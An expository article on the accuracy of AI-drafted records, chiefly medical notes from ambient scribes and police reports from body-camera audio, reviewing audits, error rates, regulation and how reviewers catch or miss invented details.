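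A confidence cut-off can still work when the evidence gets worse. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames and then with 6. The model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and Ortiz concludes that it does not detect when it lacks evidence. But its overall error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a large fall in confidence would have been unwarranted. With a fixed cut-off of 0.71, the share of questions answered dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%, and the error rate among those answers stayed at about 9%. This cut-off would also have rejected the wrong answer that Ortiz gives as an example of overconfidence, which had a confidence of 0.70.

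Those frames were probably redundant for many of the questions. It is different when a lorry drowns out the one word that matters, because the prior can supply a confident replacement.

#### What deletion hides

A filter can always meet its target by deleting more claims, because under these guarantees an empty summary counts as free of error. Mohri and Hashimoto's software also has a language model merge the remaining claims into smooth prose, which leaves no sign that any were deleted.

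In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people of that name and said it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. Its claims are accurate, but a reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

In the police example, if the draft mentioned the officer's question only through the denial of drinking, deleting the denial also removes the question. A reader may then conclude that she never asked. The gap is harder to notice in the summary than in the recording. Claims about faint speakers and dark scenes are also likely to get low scores even when they are right, so they may be deleted more often than other claims.

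The filter could instead replace each deleted claim with a note giving the time and topic, such as "[8:20, answer about drinking: not established from the recording]". The note should not include the deleted answer, because a reader who sees "he may have said no" will remember the "no".

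## Medical notes drafted from recorded consultations

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the patient's file. The doctor should then correct and sign the note. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) estimates that about 30% of physician practices use one of these programs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed audit so far, found at least one failure in 31.3% of drafts from three commercial products. It also showed that a more lenient instruction to the reviewer would have raised that figure to nearly 100%.

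### What the microphone misses

Suppose a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and asks whether it hurts there, and the patient nods. The recording contains the question, but not the place or the answer. The doctor may also feel a lump without mentioning it, or read last month's blood results on a screen. Topaz and colleagues point out that a scribe with only audio also misses body language and visible signs of distress, which a human scribe in the room might notice. These are coverage gaps, and the doctor is usually the only person who can fill them.

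The format of the note makes it harder to leave sections empty. A common format, the SOAP note, has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. In the notes a model learned from, findings presumably almost always follow the examination heading, so the model is likely to write some. If the doctor examined the patient in silence, an invented "abdomen soft" could even be true.

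Doctors can get more of their findings into the recording by saying them aloud. A camera may also help. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Menz and colleagues of simulated conversations about patients' medicines, in which a scribe with video made almost none of the omissions that occurred with audio alone. But video can also introduce errors, as the research on frame sampling shows.

AI scribes can also make mistakes with words that the microphone picks up. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played four simulated consultations to six products. All six wrote good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors, and side conversations and extra speakers affected both the transcripts and the notes. Some products wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, presumably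 because the language model used context to correct misheard words.

### The census of August 2026

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three AI scribes, most of them in August 2026 and some in June, and checked the 565 resulting notes for errors. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, so he has a commercial interest in showing that such output needs evaluation. However, the study used none of Composo's commercial products, and the researchers released their prompts and all their verified findings, with the supporting transcript passages. They withheld the notes and the scribes' names, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't recheck the figures for each scribe.

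None of the consultations involved real patients. In 57 of them, British clinicians spoke to actors, and another 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of these they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the three products processed replayed audio. The third received transcripts and produced each note in two formats.

The count worked as follows:

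1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the candidates by importance, and 5,898 passed.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if they could defensibly do so.
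4. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

After verification, 618 failures remained in 177 notes. Different passes could find the same error, so the researchers estimate that there were only about 265 distinct errors, but duplicates don't affect the number of notes. The planted details did not inflate the result either, since the rate was 18.3% for the scripts that contained them and 43.4% for the British consultations with actors. Rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but they don't rank the products fairly because the products received the consultations in different ways.

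Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also upheld all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the panel raised few false alarms. Having accepted 45 of 46 items, the clinicians may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown, or the panel's standard may be stricter than a clinician's.

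The products had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%. This figure is not an estimate for hospitals that connect the products to patient records, because nobody tested what the products do when the record and the conversation disagree.

### Examinations, allergies and names that nobody recorded

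Two of the three products wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said they would normally do an examination but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Such a description may match what the patient said, but under that heading it reads as something the doctor saw. The next doctor would give it more weight than a patient's account over the telephone.

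The census found 42 failures of this kind in ten consultations, amounting to perhaps 13 distinct errors. The researchers don't know how many of their consultations took place remotely, so they can't say how often the note of a telephone call includes an invented examination.

In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one product recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so a false record of an allergy could lead them to withhold it. A mark such as "[answer inaudible]" would have prompted someone to ask again.

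In another consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described a 32-year-old woman. Invented names and sexes made up 93 of the 618 findings, from all three products. A doctor would probably notice "Gemzar" but might miss a wrong aspirin allergy, because it looks like any other entry in a list.

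Other failures involved words that were perfectly audible:

- A clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two products recorded the splint as applied.
- A heart tracing that the patient still had to book appeared as done that day.
- A clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.
- A clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note stated that the patient had received this advice during the consultation.
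- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead.

The recordings contradict these statements. Several errors present a question or plan as a completed action, which makes the care look more thorough than it was.

Omissions were fewer, but the missing information was sometimes basic. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient. One of its notes included the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis.

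### The same notes under another instruction

The second half of the study tests how much the result depends on the reviewers. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a lenient instruction. This told the model to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence stayed the same.

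| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements (the census method) | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28% and 97% of the same notes fail, depending on the standard. The lenient review kept every error that the census method upheld and added 889 more. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which discrepancies matter. For example, the census method upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

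The lenient figure of 97% is closer to an estimate of how many notes a careful editor would want to change than of how many are dangerous. The search deliberately collected too many candidates, and one model judged each of them only once. The strict figure is more useful for a hospital worried about harm to patients, though it will miss some errors that matter.

Given the same strict instruction and the same evidence, GPT-5.5 found failures in about twice as many notes as Claude did. If GPT-5.5 had been the only reviewer, the paper's title might have given a failure rate of more than one note in two. To make error rates comparable, an auditor therefore has to publish both the instruction and the name of the model that applied it.

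The strict instruction also changes the mix of errors. Reviewers can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but they have to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the fabrication search and 6.1% of those from the omission search. At the higher rate, the omission search would have produced about 315 verified failures instead of 78.

The researchers had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. It attributed ten of the rejections to the reportedly omitted fact appearing elsewhere in the note, a reason not every auditor would accept.

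### Whether a reasonable inference counts as support

A patient describes burning stomach pain that wakes him at night and says he has taken ibuprofen on an empty stomach every day for six months. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the scribe writes "peptic ulcer disease". In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that a checker should accept this diagnosis. They work for Augnito, which sells software for clinical documentation.

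In one study, a language model wrote notes for 100 consultations and another checked each claim against the transcript. When the checker had to flag everything that nobody had explicitly stated, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, the rate was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The researchers conclude that most of the strict checker's flags resulted from the test's design rather than from errors in the notes.

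Some of the strict checker's flags were certainly false alarms. It could flag "metformin" when the patient had said "Glucophage", a brand name for the same drug, or flag a penicillin allergy in the plan because the patient had mentioned it in a different part of the consultation. The second checker's instructions corrected both problems, and it also had access to a medical knowledge base. Since all this changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in flagged claims came from accepting inferences. The second checker and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may not have flagged the same claims.

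The main dispute is over diagnoses that the doctor didn't say aloud. Vachhani and colleagues are right that a good medical note contains clinical reasoning. Doctors routinely write down working diagnoses they didn't mention during the consultation, and an AI scribe trained to avoid every inference may produce notes that are accurate but of little use. But doctors who write their own notes are recording their own reasoning. When a scribe supplies the diagnosis, the recording doesn't show that the doctor reached it, and the doctor may have considered and rejected it. Once the doctor signs the note, later readers can't tell whether the diagnosis came from the doctor or the scribe.

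Their rule also accepts standard phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs were normal. That phrase describes how the patient looked, which a microphone can't record, and a model would tend to write it even without evidence because it appears in so many notes. The rule rejects any test, drug or dose never mentioned in the consultation, so it would catch many of the worst inventions, but it would still accept some unrecorded observations.

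A scribe could avoid the dispute by asking the doctor in the note, as in "[No diagnosis stated. Peptic ulcer disease?]". The doctor could then use the inference without the note attributing it to anyone. The diagnosis would count as neither a hallucination nor a supported claim until the doctor confirmed it.

### What other audits counted

Published error rates for scribes range from under 2% to over 30%, largely because studies measure different things. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured the share of sentences with errors, while Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, measured the share of notes with errors. The table also includes three studies, led by Biro, Palm and Bergman, that Fox and colleagues describe.

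| Study | What the judges read | Who or what judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three products | AI models with a strict instruction | Notes with at least one failure | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes on real visits | The doctors who held the visits | Notes with an omission / a hallucination | 18.0% / 11.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences from notes | 50 doctors | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
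| Biro and colleagues | Notes on scripted visits from two products | Human reviewers | Omissions as a share of all errors | 83% / 54% |
| Palm and colleagues | AI and physician-written notes on the same visits | Raters answering one yes/no question | Notes with a hallucination | 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' notes |
| Bergman and colleagues | AI notes on simulated visits | An automated reviewer / clinicians without help | Notes with an error | 24.4% / 6.2% |

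The 1.47% and 31.3% figures may be closer than they look. If a note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, an error rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 36% of notes contain at least one error. Several members of Asgari's team work for Tortus AI, and people connected with the companies concerned also wrote the Palm and Bergman studies. According to Fox and colleagues, none of these company evaluations published the full method behind its numbers.

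Biro's 83% and 54% describe only the mix of 127 errors, not how often errors occurred, so they can't be compared with the share of notes that contain an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found.

Taylor's study is the only one in the table that clearly used ordinary visits with real patients. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They found no problems in 68% of the rated notes. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

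The physicians judged these notes against their own knowledge of the visit, not against a recording. They counted as an omission anything they would have included themselves, which could include a silent examination that a microphone would miss. They counted a statement as a hallucination only if it was both made up and inaccurate, so an invented statement that happened to be true would pass. Someone checking the notes against the recording would not have counted the silent examination as an omission, but would have flagged the invented statement.

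#### Are the doctors' own notes any better?

Palm's comparison suggests that AI notes contain more invented material than physicians' notes (31% versus 20%). But the 20% may be too high, because physicians can properly write down things they saw or read in the chart, and a rater who knows only the conversation might call these hallucinations. The true difference could therefore be larger than 11 percentage points, especially if the raters missed more of the inventions in the AI notes because they were plausible.

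Fox and colleagues also cite a test of eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. Blinded raters scored the AI notes lower than the human ones on every aspect of quality. But when two people used the same rating scale on 220 emergency department notes, their scores had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

The census has no human notes for comparison, so it can't show whether a scribe would make a hospital's records worse. Clinicians' own notes have plenty of gaps, as the research on reference descriptions found. In a fair test, reviewers would check both kinds of note in the same way, with access to everything the doctor saw as well as what the microphone recorded.

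### What doctors catch before signing

These error rates are all for drafts. The errors that reach the patient's file depend on the doctor who signs the note. There is little evidence on how many errors that doctor finds, and Fox and colleagues did not measure it.

Taylor and colleagues obtained editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Their individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians judged that about two thirds of the rated drafts needed no correction, so leaving a note untouched doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. Heavy editing may also be a matter of style. To find out whether doctors catch errors, researchers would need to know where the errors were before editing.

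Bergman reports that clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter. Asking more clinicians might not settle the matter. In a separate study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

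In the study of AI-drafted messages mentioned earlier, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. If they did no better with notes, at least a fifth of signed notes would still contain a failure of the kind the census counted. Doctors may do better with notes because they attended the consultation and know whether they examined the patient. But participants in a workshop run by Britain's medical device regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

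Memory is also an imperfect check. A doctor will remember that a consultation took place by telephone, but at the end of a long clinic may not remember which of twenty patients had an allergy, and so could easily leave the aspirin entry in. Fox and colleagues suggest that doctors take particular care when reviewing allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's identity, the stated diagnosis, and plans that the draft describes as already carried out.

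### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes notice errors in AI-drafted notes that the doctor missed. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* in July 2026. It includes a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 personal accounts. One patient, a health professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary. The clinic eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, did not recognize their own words in the notes on the NHS app.

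Further cases followed in August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Guardian* report on the watchdog's warning. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, and the patient was wrongly told that they had the damage. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

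People chose to send in these accounts, so they can't show how common such errors are. One patient reported that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do. The accounts of errors do show that some get past the professional, but they come only from patients who read their records and knew enough to object. Nearly 90% of poll respondents who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any scribe being used. Many of them probably had appointments without one, but patients who don't know a scribe was used have less reason to check the note.

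Topaz and colleagues warn that speech recognizers make more errors with Black patients than with white patients. Patients with limited English face a similar risk, and may also find it harder to spot a mistake in a letter and get it corrected. Relying on patients to catch errors would therefore give the least protection to some of those at greatest risk.

### Regulation in the United Kingdom

British guidance relies heavily on the clinician's review. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, covers England, Scotland and Wales. It classes a scribe as a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A product that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device, but it becomes one if the manufacturer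 advertises that it guides diagnosis or if the manufacturer adds a feature that suggests treatments.

Britain's exemption for summaries covers products that are not intended to add information beyond what the doctor and patient discussed. A scribe deliberately built to supply unspoken diagnoses would struggle to qualify, even if the diagnoses were reasonable. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator takes a similar approach and treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis that the clinician did not state. In Britain, an occasional invented diagnosis does not by itself make a scribe a medical device, because the test is what the manufacturer intends.

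Doctors' organizations have objected to the MHRA's decision. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to register their products as Class I medical devices before they could join the health service's list of scribes. The BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports criticism that the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The old rule did little to test accuracy, though, because only devices in Class IIa and above need outside certification.

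In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. They said hospital boards should make sure staff know the software can be wrong, and should monitor risks including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They also asked hospitals to buy scribes that connect to their patient records. That could prevent some of the invented names in the census, but it would not help with an inaudible answer about allergies.

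Separate NHS England guidance, which Fox and colleagues cite, requires hospitals to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own notes. But there is no agreed standard for measuring that rate. One supplier could report errors in 1.47% of sentences and another in 31% of notes, even if their products were of similar quality. To compare them, a hospital would have to run the same consultations through both products and review the notes with the same model and instruction.

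The rules may still change. In October 2026, the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare.

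## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

A police report often describes someone the officer has just arrested, who has no part in writing it and may first read it through a lawyer. The officer and the suspect may want different things from the report, whereas a doctor and patient usually want the same thing from a medical note. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official account of an incident. It influences whether a judge finds grounds for an arrest, whether the suspect waits for trial in jail, and what plea bargain the two sides reach.

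### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, also sells the best-known report-writing program, Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in March, describes these steps:

1. The officer stops recording, and the camera's audio goes to Axon's evidence system, where software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft.
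2. The officer chooses one or more recordings. The program marks files with poor sound as not recommended.
3. The officer enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, then picks a length between about 200 and 800 words.
4. The officer can speak or type further details.
5. A language model turns the transcript and these details into a first-person narrative. Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the model leaves a bracketed blank that begins with the word "INSERT".
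6. The officer corrects the draft and fills in the blanks. The program blocks any report that still contains one.
7. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and believe it matches their recollection. Each department can reword this statement.

The model's input therefore includes more than the recording. If the officer has entered an arrest for assault, that could make the model more likely to describe a threat or a blow, since reports of such arrests usually do. None of the studies described below tests whether a different charge would change the account of the same recording. An officer can also skip the recording and have the program write from spoken or typed details alone.

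The blanks are useful, but they don't prevent every unsupported statement. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a traffic stop, with a blank for the officer's reason for giving a warning. The draft also says the stop concluded with "both of us departing the scene without further incident", then leaves a blank for anything that happened after the footage ended. Audio can hardly establish that two people left without incident, even if it captures the driver's thanks.

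Draft One works from a transcript, so it can find only what people said aloud. Axon tells officers that the program cannot include unspoken information, but the model may add details that are not in the transcript.

### Describing sights to a program that only gets sound

Draft One still worked from audio in 2026, according to the March guide and *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published in late August. The program therefore misses anything that is seen but not mentioned, such as the officer photographing the broken car window, even if the camera recorded it clearly. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that the deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, gave this as a reason why officers had to add details themselves.

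Axon advises officers to get more words onto the recording by saying aloud what they see and decide, repeating what people tell them, and translating when someone speaks another language. Repeating an answer works well. If the officer had said "Two beers, then?" after the lorry passed, the man could have confirmed it and the transcript would have included the answer.

Spoken descriptions are a weaker remedy because they are evidence only of what the officer said. Suppose an officer says, while her jacket covers the lens, that a man is putting down a metal bar, when he is actually shutting a toolbox. The recording supports "the officer said that he put down a metal bar", but a draft could easily drop "the officer said that", and a checker with only the transcript might accept the claim. The same problem arises when an officer shouts "stop resisting" during a struggle. When an officer translates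 for a witness, the draft uses the officer's version of what the witness said, and a reader needs someone who speaks the witness's language to check it.

In late 2025, Axon also announced a feature that uses the transcript to prompt the officer for missing details, such as the location, the reason for a stop, or visual cues (Axon, 2025). This is a good use of the officer's memory, as long as the report identifies those details as coming from memory.

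Another feature creates one draft from several officers' recordings, which Axon promotes as a way to get a more complete account. But the report is written in the first person and signed by one officer, who may never have heard a threat that a colleague's microphone picked up from behind the house. If the draft said "he threatened us," readers could not tell whose camera recorded the words.

Some other systems do use the picture, including Code Four, which Heber City tested alongside Draft One. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), a research project with the police in Rochester, New York, has a model process sound and picture together in 30-second windows and store what it finds in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, the software retrieves the windows that seem relevant, and the model must re-examine each one before citing it. OmniEye is for training and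 review and doesn't write reports, but a system that drafts reports could recheck the recording in the same way.

### What happens to the draft

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into the department's report system, and the original disappeared when the browser window closed. After that, only the officer could say, from memory, which sentences the program had written.

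Axon seems to have added a way to keep the original AI drafts. The May 2025 edition of its *Draft One User Guide* has no chapter on keeping drafts, but the table of contents of the March 2026 edition lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". A likely reason is a new California law that requires departments to keep first drafts. In departments that use another company's report system, the officer's edited text still exists only in the browser tab until the officer copies it.

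Comparing the first draft with the final report shows what the officer changed, but not where the program got each sentence. Draft One blends the officer's spoken and typed details into the narrative and does not store them, although a log shows whether the officer provided any. If the officer in the example typed that the man had denied drinking, the denial would appear in both the first draft and the final report, and a lawyer comparing the two might assume it came from the recording.

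### Time saved, and the reports that officers write themselves

Departments buy these programs mainly to save time. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes departments that struggle to staff basic functions and repeats Axon's claim that Draft One halves the time a report takes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that some companies, including Axon, have claimed savings of 80% to 90%.

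Fortune (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search. Draft One produced a report in eight seconds, and he said it was better than any he could have written. It included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing.

The independent evidence on time is less favourable. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man’s hand*, ran a randomized trial with 85 participants in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. Officers who used Draft One wrote reports no faster than those who did not. Adams told KQED that the trial covered one agency, one outcome and one point in time, and the software has had two years to improve since then. But the Anchorage police also found no time saved, and a 2025 study that Adams cites found that each incident took 18.5 minutes longer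 with a different AI tool.

The program generates a draft in eight seconds, but the officer still has to read it, fill in the blanks and check it. A department probably can't get the full time saving if its officers check drafts carefully. For example, if the program saves 30 minutes and the officer replays a 12-minute recording, the saving falls to 18 minutes, or less if the officer stops to make corrections.

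A better argument for the tools is that officers' own reports have faults. *Police Reports of Mock Suspect Interrogations* (Kassin, Kukucka and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced officers each questioned two innocent suspects about a mock crime and wrote a report. The researchers secretly recorded the sessions and found that the officers often left out how they had pressured the suspects, for instance by confronting them or presenting false evidence. A program that works from a transcript lacks the officer's motive for self-protection, and it can keep remarks that the officer forgot or would rather omit. But the officer can delete those remarks before signing, and nobody will know unless someone keeps the first draft.

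### Two blind studies of quality

Researchers have tested whether Draft One improves police reports by having experts rate reports without knowing how officers wrote them. Adams and colleagues (2026) recruited 92 police supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. The supervisors gave 354 ratings to 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of which were written with Draft One, according to the ACLU. Axon ran its study with outside partners and used 24 experts from law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. The Axon results below come from the company's summary, *Draft One*.

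| | Adams and colleagues (2026) | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI did better on | No measure of quality | Terminology and coherence |
| No clear difference | Overall quality and approval | Completeness, neutrality and objectivity |
| Reports with AI did worse on | Accuracy | No measure in the summary |

Axon's list does not include accuracy, the only quality on which Adams and colleagues found a significant difference. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to, since a report can have better terminology and still be less accurate.

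The evidence on accuracy is suggestive rather than strong. The effect was moderate, moving a typical report from the 50th percentile of rated accuracy to about the 36th, with *p* = 0.038. But the reviewers rated six qualities. If AI made no difference to any of them, and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be

1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶ ≈ 21%

Adams and colleagues also point out that AI reports scored lower on all six qualities. If the six scores were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, the probability of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. But the scores are probably not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several qualities at once.

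A more basic problem is that nobody can tell from reading a report whether it matches what happened. The supervisors could notice contradictions, vagueness or an unlikely sequence of events, but a plausible invention would look accurate. Neither the abstract of the Adams study nor Axon's summary mentions any comparison with the recordings, so both studies are evidence about how reports read.

The supervisors' decisions are still informative, because approving reports is their job. They approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, and their guesses about which ones involved AI were no better than chance. They rated the AI reports as less complete, as one would expect from a program that cannot see. The equal approval rates are hard to reconcile with the ACLU's view that the low accuracy ratings are a sign that experienced police managers are not fooled by AI writing. If supervisors noticed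 a difference in accuracy, it did not change how often they approved the reports.

Axon has an obvious interest in a favourable study. Stanley argues that companies like Axon may also have an interest in what the reports contain, because they sell other equipment to the police. Axon makes the Taser, so it would benefit if drafts left out Taser failures or described Taser use in flattering terms. He presents this as a possibility. It would be hard to detect because automatic checkers are worst at finding omissions.

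### Comparing accounts with the footage

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, found that earlier studies of AI tools for police footage had measured adoption and time saved but had not checked whether each reported event was in the recording. They made that check on three general models from 2026 that accept both sound and picture, and on their own system, which combines separate programs for sound and picture. They did not test Draft One or any other commercial report-writing tool. They used 27 body-camera recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in total.

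Each system listed events from 16 categories, such as handcuffing or Taser use, and gave the time and people involved for each. It also transcribed the speech and labelled each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. GPT-5 then standardized the labels without adding or removing events. Another model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, judged whether the recording supported each event.

| System | Events without support in the recording | Utterances with the right speaker | Event score (F1) |
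|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 13.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 69.2% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 63.8% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 52.4% | 49.7% |

Even with the best system, about one in seven reported events lacked support. The errors about who said what may matter more, since a bystander's threat can be attributed to the suspect.

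The "unsupported" group includes events with partial support, uncertain events and duplicates, and an utterance counts as wrongly attributed even if the system missed it altogether, so these figures don't measure how often the systems invent things. Most of the recordings came from news outlets, which prefer dramatic incidents, and the models' training data may have included coverage of them. An ordinary visit about a damaged car might be easier. But disputed reports are often about dramatic incidents, and the systems did worst on the three recordings with the most shouting or crowd noise, where their event scores ranged from 37.8% to 49.7%.

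The automatic judge was fairly reliable. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 events and accepted just one of the 25 they considered unsupported. With only 25 such events, however, its true rate of wrongly accepting them could be almost one in five.

Mustafa and Husain also write that they know of no earlier published test of models that analyse body-camera images. They seem to have missed *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), published in July. The dataset contains 185 hours of public footage from police in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

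According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the best of 12 models correctly identified what was happening in one-minute clips about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had difficulty with the label "Weapon Out", which marks one of the most important facts a police report can contain.

Jihoon Chung, one of the researchers, considers even 95% accuracy too low for real use. Errors add up over a recording, as they do over the claims in a summary. If they are independent, a model with 77% accuracy per minute gets a whole 12-minute recording right 4% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy does so 54% of the time.

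The named models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so 77% probably understates what the best models can do now. Mustafa and Husain's test is the closest to an update, but it used different footage and a different score, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure how much the models have improved. Neither study covers the specialized products that police departments already use.

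### The officer as the safeguard

Axon makes the officer responsible for the report's accuracy. The officer was there and can compare the draft with memory, but this works only if reading the draft doesn't change what the officer remembers.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details made their memory of the incident less accurate and changed how they perceived it, particularly if they identified strongly with the police.

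The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage. Their journal abstract describes these as "largely effective", while their conference abstract from May, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as "partial". The safeguards evidently reduced the damage without removing it, but neither abstract gives the size of the effect, so it's unclear how much a department should rely on them.

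People can be misled about an event they saw, though an officer who attended an incident may be harder to mislead than participants who read about it. CREST's *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news* describes a study in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer striking an unarmed civilian with a baton, and also read the officer's report, which contained many errors. When asked about the incident, they frequently gave answers that matched the report. The officer wrote that report, so the danger is not specific to AI. But officers used to produce the first account from memory, and with AI they read a generated draft before writing anything down.

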